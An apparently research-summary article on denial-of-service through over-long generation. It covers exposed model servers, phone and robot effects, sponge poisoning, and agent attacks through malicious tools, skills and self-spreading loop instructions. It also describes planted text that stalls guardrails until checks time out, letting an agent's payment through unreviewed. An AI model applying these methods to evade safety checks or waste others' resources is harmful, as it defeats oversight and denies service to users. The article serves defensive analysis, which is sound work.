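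Registration checks make extra accounts harder to obtain, but they also deter honest new users. Large companies can treat the money they lose to some abuse as a cost of attracting customers. A small provider has less money to lose and fewer staff to monitor user accounts.

### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run a model at home or at work expose it to strangers by mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains that a simple settings change can open it to the internet.

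Security researchers have published very different counts:

- Cisco Talos found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in a quick search, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports.
- SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,000, nearly a third of them in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. On 48% of these servers, the model could also call other software.
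- Cyera put the number above 300,000 in a warning that ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) passed on in May.

The counts come from different searches, so they do not show how fast the number of these servers is growing. They also do not show how many of the servers strangers have overloaded. Cyera warned about a flaw that could let attackers steal data from memory, and the other researchers worried mainly about misuse of the models and connected tools.

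An open server is nonetheless an easy target for over-long generation. If it requires no password, the attacker needs no account, and the owner has no customer to bill or suspend. If a home computer can generate 50 tokens per second in total, one answer of 32,768 tokens takes almost 11 minutes, so six such requests an hour would keep it constantly busy. The owner might notice only that the computer is hot and slow to answer their own questions.

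The person sending the requests may not want to cause harm. OffSeq lists "LLMjacking", the use of someone else's model or account without permission, among the risks. Such a person wants the answers, but a long task would occupy the computer just as an attack would.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek's disruption is the best-known real case in this field, and published accounts give two explanations for it. The Chinese company had just released R1, a reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention. Pandagle (2025), in *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations*, used the company's status page to show that the web service was unavailable for part of 14 January and that the R1 developer interface had trouble on 26 January.

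The most serious problems came on Monday 27 January. NTD's *DeepSeek Says It Will Limit User Registration After ‘Large-Scale Malicious’ Attacks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek declared a "major outage" affecting logins and developer access. The company then restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" in a notice quoted in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The same day, Reuters (2025) also described the restriction as a response to a cyberattack.

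DeepSeek's notice did not describe the attack, and the company did not answer The Record's questions about who or what was behind it. Protos' *Chinese OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits signups after ‘large-scale attack’* said that neither the attacker nor the method was clear. SC Magazine UK's *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch* reported a suspicion that it was a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic and doesn't require long answers.

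The other explanation is that demand exceeded the available computing power. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that R1 drew enormous traffic and that the computing power needed for its long reasoning had been underestimated. They present this as an example of ordinary use causing a disruption. Their only reference is a post on Binance Square, a cryptocurrency exchange's social network, which is weak evidence for what happened inside DeepSeek's data centres.

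That post is dated 26 January and is about the R1 developer interface, so it cannot explain the outage of the following day. The two accounts may describe different events. But demand was also high on 27 January. Verdict reports that website outages earlier that day coincided with DeepSeek's app reaching first place among free apps in the US App Store. If the service was already close to its limit, an attack would have needed less traffic to succeed.

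DeepSeek could settle the question with its own records, but its public notice gives no data on connections, accounts or answer lengths. A network flood would appear as a jump in connections, many of which might never reach the model. A surge of new users would appear as many accounts asking varied questions and getting answers of normal length for a reasoning model. Provoked over-long generation would probably appear as a group of accounts whose answers repeatedly reached the output cap.

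DeepSeek's service was so large that a small attack of this kind is unlikely to have been the whole cause. To take up 10% of the output that DeepSeek reported a month later, an attacker would have had to trigger about 356 answers of 32,768 tokens each per minute. DeepSeek may have had less capacity in January, and a little extra load can overload a service that is nearly full, but ten requests a minute would still have been a tiny part of its traffic.

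None of these accounts confirms an outage caused by someone deliberately provoking over-long answers. The reading list in OWASP's 2025 entry includes an item about a real incident at Sourcegraph, a company that makes programming tools. The item's title mentions manipulated usage limits and a denial-of-service attack, which suggests the attacker used a method other than prompts that keep a model writing.

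The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Small providers seldom publish technical accounts of failures, and a reseller has little reason to disclose an unexpected bill. Operators who record only the number of requests and the total tokens also cannot distinguish an attack from a busy day of legitimate reasoning tasks.

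## What does excess generation do to phones, embedded boards and robots?

When a phone or robot runs its own model, an over-long answer mainly harms the device's owner. Like the server described earlier, these devices usually handle one request at a time, but the requests left waiting come from the same person or from other programs on the device. No second machine can take over, unless a phone with a connection sends the question to a cloud service, and people often run a model locally because they have no connection or want to keep their data private.

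The owner of a phone, embedded board or robot writes most of its requests, so an attacker has to act indirectly, through a document the model summarises, a sign in front of the device's camera or a tampered model that the owner downloads. A phone user can see that an answer is rambling and stop it, but a robot working alone may have nobody there to do so.

### A long answer on a phone

Suppose a device generates 10 tokens per second and draws 5 watts. A 300-token answer takes 30 seconds. An 8,192-token answer takes nearly 14 minutes and uses about 1.1 watt-hours.

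Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) replace these assumptions with measurements in *LLM Inference at the Edge*. They ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on two phones and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer to which they added a Hailo-10H neural-network chip. Each device answered the same prompt 20 times, with one-second pauses between runs. The table uses the speed each device settled into.

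| Device | Tokens per second | 300 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Energy for 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed device | 10 | 30 s | 13.7 min | 1.1 Wh |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 23.7 | 13 s | 5.8 min | About 2.5% of the battery |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10.4 | 29 s | 13.2 min | 0.33 Wh, about 1.8% of the battery |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 43 s | 19.7 min | 0.62 Wh |

The assumed speed is close to the Samsung's, but the assumed power is more than three times the roughly 1.5 watts the Samsung drew with its screen off. A lit screen would add to that draw. The Raspberry Pi's energy figure is doubtful because its measured power under load, 1.87 watts, is lower than the 3.5 watts the same paper lists for the idle device. At 3.5 watts, the long answer would use about 1.2 watt-hours.

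The figures for 8,192 tokens are extrapolations, because Tummalapalli and colleagues limited the context to 2,048 tokens and the longest answer on these three devices was 819 tokens. The times also exclude reading the prompt, which took the iPhone half a second and the Samsung about 91 seconds. The Samsung was slower mainly because of software settings chosen to keep it cool.

One over-long answer therefore blocks a phone for several minutes but barely affects its battery. To empty the battery, an attacker would have to keep the model writing. At the measured rates, this would take just under four hours on the iPhone and about 12 on the Samsung, although the Samsung spent more than half of that time reading prompts. The user would probably notice that the phone was hot and busy for so long, unless the model ran in the background.

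### Memory shared with other programs

A data-centre card normally has its own memory, most of which the serving software can use for the model. On phones and many embedded boards, the processor, the graphics unit and every program share the same memory, so a growing KV cache can take memory from unrelated programs.

Qwen 2.5 1.5B needs about 29 kB of cache per token at 16-bit precision, by the formula given earlier. An answer of 8,192 tokens takes up 235 MB. At the model's maximum context of 32,768 tokens, the cache would reach 940 MB, roughly the size of the compressed model. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory in total, so it could probably hold both, but the operating system might close other apps to make room.

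Larger models leave much less memory for the cache. Qwen3-8B needs about 4.1 GB for its weights even at 4 bits per parameter, and a cache of 32,768 tokens would add 4.8 GB, bringing the total to about 8.9 GB, more than an 8 GB phone can hold. The phone would have to stop generating the answer or close the app that runs the model. When memory is full, servers make requests wait, but that doesn't help a device whose only running request is filling the memory.

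A fixed context limit, like the one in these tests, prevents this growth. It doesn't necessarily limit how long generation runs, because some software discards the oldest tokens and continues generating.

### Heat that outlasts the answer

Phones have no fan, so heat leaves them slowly. When the processor gets too hot, the device lowers the processor's clock speed, which is called thermal throttling. The iPhone generated up to 40.5 tokens per second when cool. It slowed to about 25 from the third answer and to 23.7 from the seventeenth, 41.5% below its peak.

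An answer of 8,192 tokens is as long as ten of the test answers combined. If the phone slowed down at the same point as in the test, the answer would take about 5.1 minutes, while a 300-token answer on a cool phone takes 7.4 seconds. The long answer has 27 times as many tokens but would take about 41 times as long. A 300-token answer after it would take 12 seconds instead of 7.4, and a second over-long answer would push the phone into its hottest state.

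The Samsung lost only 15% of its peak speed, but Tummalapalli and colleagues had turned off the screen and reduced the load to avoid the severe throttling they saw in earlier runs. The Raspberry Pi didn't slow down, but it was the slowest of the three devices, so its owner would still wait longest for an over-long answer.

A short pause may not restore a hot phone's speed. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), the phone began training at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89 in every plugged-in run. After ten minutes of work and a two-minute pause, it returned to the slow speed within minutes. Training is heavier work than answering questions, so phones that only generate text may recover faster, but the result suggests that the slowdown can continue after the answer that caused it is finished.

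Embedded boards often have a fan but may work in much hotter places. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran Qwen3-8B continuously for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA board used in robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 48 °C. The board began to throttle after about 22 minutes, when its hottest part reached 98.6 °C. From 45 minutes on, the time to first token was 2.43 times as long as before throttling, but the time per output token was only 1.11 times as long.

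Throttling lowers computing speed, which slows prefill more than decode, because decode is limited by memory reads. On this board, the heat from a long answer would therefore delay the start of the next answer more than it slowed the long answer itself. But a single answer would have to run for more than 20 minutes to cause throttling under these conditions. Throttling would be more likely with several answers in a row, or if other programs had already heated the board.

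Heat also affects programs that don't use the model. The Jetson's processor, graphics unit and memory share one heat sink. Lu and colleagues found that each degree of warming in the graphics unit warmed the main processor by 0.86 °C, even though the test load ran only on the graphics unit. In the 150-minute run, the board slowed its main processor too, and the original speed returned only after a restart. A robot's navigation software might run on that processor, but the tests didn't include any, so they don't show that a robot would fail.

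Running the board more slowly from the start delays throttling. One setting cut power use by 36% and more than doubled the time before throttling began, but each token took 17% longer to generate.

### Poisoned models on phones and wearables

The attack studies closest to real phones don't involve language models. They use sponge poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the finished model uses more energy on every input. Like the early sponge inputs for image networks, it leaves the chip fewer zeros to skip. The attacker adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network for producing fewer of them:

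$$L_{\text{sponge}} = L - \lambda \sum_{j} \frac{\phi_j^2}{\phi_j^2 + \sigma}$$

Here *L* is the ordinary training error, *φ*ⱼ is the output of one unit in the network, *σ* is a tiny constant and *λ* sets the strength of the attack. Each fraction is 0 when the unit's output is 0 and close to 1 otherwise, so the sum roughly counts the calculations the chip can't skip.

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023; not the team behind Fill and Squeeze) tested sponge poisoning on two phones with MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, small networks that classify images. They poisoned a quarter of the training data, then had each phone classify images continuously.

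| Phone chip | Network | Battery used, normal model | Battery used, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 17–21% |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% |
| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18–19% |
| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% |

The evidence that the poisoned models use more energy is mixed. In the largest increase, battery use rose from 16% to 21%, or by almost a third, but the phone's own power readings suggest a much smaller effect. Average power rose by 12% while the main part of the test finished 9% sooner, so energy use (power multiplied by time) rose by only about 2%. With MobileNetV2 on the same phone, average power fell slightly even though the battery indicator showed greater use.

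Poisoning barely slowed the phones. MobileNetV3 ran slightly faster on both, and the largest slowdown was about 4%, for MobileNetV2 on the phone with the older chip. The battery of the phone with the newer chip was generally more sensitive to poisoning, and Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the chip's more advanced hardware for neural networks.

Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, applied sponge poisoning to networks that recognise activities such as walking from motion sensors. They report that energy use and delay increased with the share of poisoned training data. As a defence, they tried pruning, which removes the less important connections or units from a trained network. Removing 10% of the units markedly reduced energy use and delay while accuracy stayed about the same, but heavier pruning reduced accuracy.

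The team simulated all this on a desktop computer with an RTX 4070 Ti Super, so the results don't show how long a watch's battery would last. Some of the energy readings were so small that the measuring software recorded them as almost zero, and the models differed only slightly. Pruning also reduced the energy the normal models used, so it may have offset the extra energy use without specifically removing the effect of the poisoning.

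Two lessons from these studies probably apply to language models. A model can use more resources while its answers stay correct, as happened under OverThink, so checking the answers may not reveal the increase. The effect also depends on the chip, so a result from a server or simulator doesn't predict what will happen on a particular phone.

The percentages don't apply to over-long generation, which increases the number of passes through the network, whereas sponge poisoning increases the work in each pass. An answer of 8,192 tokens instead of 300 requires about 27 times as many decoding steps, a far larger increase in work than any measured on these phones. Pruning a language model could reduce the computation needed for each token, but the model might still write thousands of unnecessary tokens.

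### When a slow answer becomes a missed deadline

A robot can tolerate some delay, so a slower model does not always cause a failure. Suppose a robot normally needs *T* seconds to make a decision, of which the model takes *m*, and has to act within *D* seconds. If an attack makes the model *k* times as slow, the robot misses its deadline when

$$T + (k-1)m > D, \quad \text{or} \quad k > 1 + \frac{D-T}{m}$$

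For example, if the deadline is 2 seconds and everything except the model takes 0.4 seconds, the model has 1.6 seconds to finish. A model that normally takes 0.8 seconds will miss the deadline if it takes more than twice as long as usual. If it normally takes only 0.4 seconds, the robot can tolerate a fourfold slowdown.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that most research measures how much the model slows down and leaves out the rest of the system. They consider the model's share of the time, the spare time before the deadline, whether a limit stops the model early, whether delays accumulate, whether other parts of the system share the overloaded hardware, and what the system does when an answer is late. For example, a delivery robot may block a corridor if it stops to wait for a late answer, or hit something if it continues with its last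 instruction.

They also distinguish slow models from attacks that stop a robot without giving the model extra work. For example, a robot that stands still after reading a false "stop" instruction is unavailable, but a time limit on the model would not help.

Much of the research on vehicles concerns systems other than language models. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list attacks on object detectors for cameras and for lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A detector first proposes many possible objects and then discards duplicates. The attacks make it keep far more of the proposed objects, which adds work for later stages. This can slow a vehicle's perception, but it doesn't involve over-long text.

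### A printed sign in front of a robot

Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, tested over-long generation using a real camera on a small robotic vehicle. They used vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The developer's prompt asked for a driving decision in one sentence. The attacker could change only what the camera saw, so they placed a readable sign in the scene with wording that encouraged long reasoning.

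The researchers searched for effective wordings on Gemma3-27B, then tested the best four on three models with 3,000 road photographs. The slowdown ranged from 1.15-fold to 6.96-fold. Random text had almost no effect, which suggests that the meaning of the words caused the delay, not just the presence of text.

They then printed a sign on A3 paper and stood it about 1.9 metres from the vehicle's camera in an office.

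| Model | Increase in tokens | Increase in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 4.85-fold | 4.74-fold |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.71-fold | 2.06-fold |
| Gemma3 | 2.08-fold | 2.03-fold |

The test shows that a printed sign seen through a real camera can lengthen a model's answer, even if the attacker cannot access the model's weights or prompt. We can't tell from it what would happen to a robot at work, because the scene was static and Han and colleagues took the median of only three measurements. The models also ran on A100 data-centre cards, so the test gives no figures for heat, battery use or memory on the vehicle itself.

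The team didn't report a missed deadline either. In one of their photograph examples, an ordinary answer of 115 tokens took 8.2 seconds without an effective attack. A model that slow could help plan a route or choose a task, but a vehicle would need a faster system for emergency braking. Delaying the model would then slow the vehicle's planning without disabling its brakes.

### A simulated driver takeover

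Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VidDoS*, come closest to demonstrating a missed deadline, but only in simulation. They attacked models that answer questions about driving video, such as whether a human should take over. The normal answer is often "yes" or "no". They used the models' weights to compute a small image patch that made the models keep generating text, and inserted it into every frame. The table shows the mean time per answer, in seconds, on two driving-video datasets.

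| Model | BDDX, normal | BDDX, attacked | D²-City, normal | D²-City, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 1.12 | 9.38 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.16 | 15.57 | 0.73 | 10.66 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 0.38 | 11.47 | 0.38 | 6.64 |

The worst result Tang and colleagues report is an added delay of 15.4 seconds, a slowdown of about 97-fold. They describe it as more than 15-fold, but 15.4 is the number of seconds added, not the ratio. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 210 metres in that time.

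The safety test assumes that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control. If 10 seconds are available in total, for example, the model has to answer within 7.28 seconds. By that standard, all three models would be too slow on the attacked BDDX videos, but only Qwen3-VL would be too slow on D²-City.

The simulated system also finishes each answer before it starts the next, so delays accumulate. If a new question arrives every Δ*t* seconds and answer *t* takes *τ*ₜ seconds to generate, the total delay is

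$$\tau_t^{\text{total}} = \tau_t + \max(0,\ \tau_{t-1}^{\text{total}} - \Delta t)$$

If each answer takes 10.66 seconds to generate and a question arrives every 5 seconds, the first answer is ready 10.66 seconds after its question arrives, the second 16.32 seconds after, and the third 21.98 seconds after. The model would soon be analysing a stretch of road that the car had already left. Discarding outdated questions could prevent this build-up, but each answer would still take more than 10 seconds.

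The result also depends on an output cap of 512 tokens, which is more than a yes-or-no question needs. The attacked Qwen3-VL model took about 0.04 seconds per token on BDDX, so with a cap of 10 tokens it would have stopped after about half a second. The car might still not get a usable answer, but its software would detect this in time to alert the driver. The researchers inserted the patch into the video digitally, so a real attacker would need access to the video feed or a way to place a physical patch in the camera's view.

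Other papers only assert the danger to robots and vehicles. Miao and colleagues, for example, include delayed robots and cars in the threat model for Chatter Attack, but they tested it on a service running on an A800, a data-centre card. A robot that relied on a reasoning model could plausibly respond late under this attack. Whether it would miss a deadline depends on its spare time, its output cap and what it does while it waits, and a server test measures none of these.

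## How can excess generation stall a multi-step task run by an agent?

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to finish one task. At each step, the model reads the task and all earlier steps, then either gives its final answer or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An output cap limits the length of each response, but not the number of responses.

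Suppose the model starts with a context of *n* tokens, and each of *k* steps adds *o* tokens of output and *r* tokens of tool results. If the agent keeps everything in its context, the model writes *ko* tokens in total and reads

$$kn + (o+r)\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

The table assumes a 2,000-token start, 500-token tool results and responses that all reach a cap of 1,000 tokens.

| Steps | Tokens written | Tokens read |
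|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 87,500 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,937,500 |

Although every response stays within the cap, going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the output by 5 and, because each step re-reads the earlier text, the input by 22. A server that still has the KV cache for that text can reuse it, so re-reading takes much less computation, but the text still takes up memory whenever a step is running.

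Long answers to other people's requests can also stall an agent. Each step is a new request, so an agent on a shared server has to queue again each time. In the Fill and Squeeze tests on Qwen3-8B, the attack raised the mean time to first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds. A 20-step task would therefore spend a total of 3 seconds waiting without the attack and almost 4 minutes with it. The slowest 1% of requests during the attack waited about 400 seconds or more. If these were spread evenly, a 20-step task would have an 18% chance of including at least one.

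### A tool that withholds its result

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who controls a tool that the agent has good reason to use. The tool connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. It returns the correct result only after the agent has called it several times, each time passing it a long, useless piece of text. The attacker changes only the tool's descriptions and messages, and an automated search refines the wording.

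The tests covered six models on a server with eight H200 GPUs, using 464 tasks that each needed one tool. Each response was capped at 16,384 tokens. The table shows results for the 261 tasks from ToolBench, one of the two task collections used. The last column shows how much the attack reduced the throughput of an ordinary workload on the same server.

| Model | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Correct, normal | Prolonged and correct, attacked | Loss of throughput |
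|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 95.0% | 83.1% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 86.6% | 78.9% | 45% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 90.4% | 84.3% | 65% |

The largest increase, 658-fold, was for Mistral Large on the other collection, BFCL, where its normal output averaged only 87 tokens. The smallest was 66-fold. The averages reached 58% to 92% of 98,304 tokens, the total if all six calls ran to the cap. OverThink, which acts within a single response, never averaged more than about 13,000 tokens in the same tests and barely affected the other workload.

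Qwen-3-32B's task success rate fell by 14 percentage points under the attack, although Zhou, Zheng and colleagues say that task success remains high. It did remain high for Llama-3.3-70B. The success rate under attack counts only runs that were both prolonged and correct, so some of the runs missing from Qwen's figure may have ended correctly without the extra calls.

The ordinary workload lost about half its throughput on average. Peak KV cache use rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, so the memory apparently never filled up. Preemption therefore probably explains less of the loss than the slower decoding steps that result from reading a larger cache. The server ran 25 queries at a time, so a single poisoned task would probably have a much smaller effect.

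Two other projects prolonged agents' tasks by similar means. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 malicious tools that lead an agent into cycles of individually reasonable-looking calls. The cycles multiplied token use by up to 142.4 and worsened the results of some tasks. Settings that make a model write more concisely did not reliably prevent them. *OTora*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer generated up to ten times as many reasoning tokens and took roughly ten times as long, with accuracy close to normal.

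### What happened in a working assistant

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used a simulator in which tools returned fixed placeholder results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tried a similar attack with real, paid model calls on their own installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw's users can add functions called skills, and its public registry offers more than 5,700. The researchers installed a malicious skill that also demanded several rounds of long, useless text.

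OpenClaw gives the models general-purpose tools, so they avoided much of the writing by creating short scripts to generate the text. Output never exceeded 5,333 tokens, and most of the extra load came from reprocessing the context at every step. The table compares a normal request with the most demanding version of the attack.

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Output tokens, attacked | Cost, normal | Cost, attacked |
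|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 1,273 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 3,667 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5,333 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

These costs are upper bounds. Dong, Feng and Wang applied the full list price to all input, but more than 90% of the input in the attacked runs came from a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked Gemini request would cost about 6 cents instead of 29. That would still be 11 times the cost of a normal request with the same discount.

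The attack mainly cost money rather than time. In the two successful runs with published times, it added 56 seconds for Gemini and 24 seconds for DeepSeek. Gemini used 8.9 times its normal number of tokens in that run, but the table lists 16.4 times for the same version of the attack, so any single ratio is only a rough guide. The Claude run was the most expensive and did not produce the expected result. Its context had filled up, and the software had condensed the earlier conversation to make room.

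A skill can also raise costs without being used, because OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to every model call. A skill with very long instructions therefore makes unrelated tasks more expensive. Scheduled tasks would repeat that cost without anyone monitoring them. Dong, Feng and Wang describe both risks but do not measure them.

### Loops that spread between agents

In a group of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a loop can spread. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction that makes an agent repeat it and pass it on to every agent within reach. They counted an agent as blocked if it kept giving the same useless response.

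The tests used groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents on AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks. With ten agents, the new attack blocked between 30% of the group (GPT-3.5-turbo on AutoGen) and 92% (GPT-4o-mini on Camel). A simpler instruction to repeat an action and tell others to do the same blocked 31% to 64%. With GPT-3.5-turbo on AutoGen, however, the new attack blocked fewer agents than the simpler instruction at all three group sizes: 70% compared with 87% in groups of three, 22% with 74% in groups of five, and 30% with 31% in groups of ten.

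The attack's effect also depended on how the agents were connected. In a star, where every agent communicates through a central one, the attack blocked 92% to 98% of the agents and peaked after about four turns. In a chain, it blocked 78% to 88% and peaked after about six turns. Central coordinators are common, and a loop can spread through one to all the other agents in a few steps.

Zhou, Li and colleagues measured blocked agents and turns, but not tokens or seconds. In a hypothetical conversation shared by ten agents, each adding 500 tokens per turn, the agents would write 100,000 tokens in 20 turns. They would also read about 9.5 million, because each agent rereads the whole conversation every turn. The study used models from early 2025 or before, so its percentages may not apply to current ones.

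### Waiting for the safety check

Many agents now have a guardrail, a model that reads each proposed action and the material behind it, then allows or blocks the action. If the agent has to wait for the verdict, the time for a task of *k* steps is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a_i + g_i)$$

where *a*ᵢ is the time for the agent's own work at step *i* and *g*ᵢ is the time for the check. A slow guardrail therefore stalls the task even if the agent's own model works at normal speed.

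In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in material that agents would read, which made a guardrail's analysis much longer. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the guardrail. In the web test, an agent carried out ten tasks in a mock online shop.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Mean guardrail delay per step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s |
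| Attack, agent waits | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s |
| Attack, agent proceeds after 30 s | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s |
| Attack, guardrail blocks after 30 s | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s |

If the agent's own work takes 5 seconds per step, a 20-step task takes about 2 minutes at the normal delay and more than 13 minutes with a delay of 35.28 seconds per step. The last delay in the table is longer than the 30-second limit, so those steps probably included more than one check.

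Several agents often share one guardrail, so the delay also reaches agents that never saw the planted text. In a test with four workers and a guardrail that handled one check at a time, the harmless workers waited 113 to 146 seconds and throughput fell by 23.3%. This is the same head-of-line blocking that occurs in a model server, but it happens at the guardrail. The longest single check in the multi-agent tests took 730.8 seconds, 148 times the normal duration, but the average increase was 1.6-fold to 10.3-fold, depending on where the text entered the system.

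Two other results need more caution. For desktop agents, the delay per action rose from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds across three checks. However, the guardrail had learned to stop after a short answer, and the researchers forced it to continue past that point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do. For coding agents, Zhou, Wang and colleagues say that the guardrail's time per task rises from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. They seem to have calculated the longer time by multiplying the normal time by the average increase in tokens, 25.9-fold, rather than measuring it.

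### Proceeding unchecked or stopping

A time limit on the check bounds the delay, but the operator must decide what happens when it expires. If the agent proceeds, an attacker can bypass the guardrail by delaying the check until it times out. In the checkout task, the check timed out on 10 of the agent's 11 steps, and the agent submitted a payment without review. In the multi-agent tests, the guardrail used up its token budget and let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

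If the system blocks the action instead, the attacker has denied service. In the web test, this policy blocked 34 of 55 actions. Waiting without a limit avoids both outcomes but is hardly practical, because the checkout task then took nearly 22 minutes.

The completion rates differ by only one to three tasks out of ten, which is too little to show which policy is best. The agent completed more tasks when it proceeded after a timeout than it did without an attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute this to skipping checks that would have wrongly blocked legitimate actions, so a higher completion rate can mean less protection. The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the step in the task, since an unchecked product search does little damage but an unchecked payment may be irreversible.

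### Loops without an attacker

Agents can also get stuck by accident, for example by retrying a broken tool or repeatedly revising a finished answer. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe another case, in which agents that operate a computer start background processes without a clear condition for ending them. These processes can keep using the machine after the agent has answered, and a token budget won't detect processes that don't call the model.

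Provoked and accidental loops differ mainly in their cause. A provoked loop should recur whenever an agent uses the same tool or reads the same document, and it should stop when the operator removes that source. An accidental loop may depend on a temporary fault or on chance in the model's sampling, so the same task may work on the next attempt. A single record of repeated calls may not be enough to tell them apart.

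Measured rates of accidental loops in 2026 agents are hard to find, and the attack studies were not designed to measure them. The normal runs in *Beyond Max Tokens* give a rough limit for simple tasks. Mistral Large averaged 87 output tokens on 203 BFCL tasks, or about 17,700 tokens in total, so at most one response could have reached the 16,384-token cap. But those tasks needed only one tool, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to enter a loop. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a loop at each step, it would do so in 0.1% of one-step tasks but almost 5% of 50-step tasks.

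## How is availability risk from generation length assessed?

Risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Research on over-long generation mostly measures answer length, which is only the first step toward harm. Whether long answers cause an outage depends on the hardware, the serving software and other traffic, so an assessment has to trace their effect from the model to the people waiting for a response.

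### Three levels of measurement

Studies of excess generation report different measures, which makes the studies hard to compare. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring at three levels and recommend that every study report at least one measure from each level.

| Level | Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Output length | How far an input lengthens answers | The cost of each token and the effect on other users |
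| Model | Latency | How long a request takes | Other people's delays, if the test times only the long request |
| Hardware | GPU use | How busy the card is | Whether the card could take on more work |
| Hardware | Memory use | How close the card is to running out | How full the KV cache is, if the software reserves the space in advance |
| Application | Throughput | How much work the service completes | Who waits, and for how long |

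Zhang and colleagues consider output length an insufficient measure because the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of resources, depending on the model, the decoding method and the type of input. A more basic problem is that length alone cannot establish denial of service. Long answers hardly delayed other users in one of the tests by Wang and colleagues but overloaded the slower server in the ThinkTrap study.

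Hardware measures can also mislead. GPU use usually means the share of time the card is doing any work at all, so one long answer can push it close to 100% while the server still has room for many more requests. Memory use can hide a shortage. vLLM claims most of the card's memory when it starts, so the standard reading hardly changes between an idle server and one that is about to preempt requests. The share of the KV cache in use and the number of preemptions are more informative.

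The survey defines throughput as completed requests or tasks, so a steady token rate can't hide a drop in completed work. But the total may include the attacker's requests, and it doesn't show how unevenly the service treats other users. Zhang and colleagues advise reading throughput together with latency. For availability, the most useful latency metric is ordinary users' time to first token, measured separately from the long requests.

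### The Over-Generation Factor and the stall rate

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, built a benchmark for attackers who can only send prompts and read the answers, although they also know how the model divides text into tokens. Its main measure is the Over-Generation Factor:

$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

OGF is *L*/*C*, where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer and *C* is the model's nominal context window, the amount of text it can normally take into account. An answer stalls if it reaches the output cap without an end-of-sequence token, and the stall rate is the share of answers that stall. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a cap of 16,384, an answer of 8,192 tokens has an OGF of 2, and a stalled answer has an OGF of 4.

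The benchmark compares two automated attackers. EOGen searches for prompts of three to seven tokens by repeatedly recombining and altering the ones that produced the longest answers. RL-GOAL is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens. Manu and colleagues trained it against LLaMA-2-7B, then ran it 1,000 times on each of four models.

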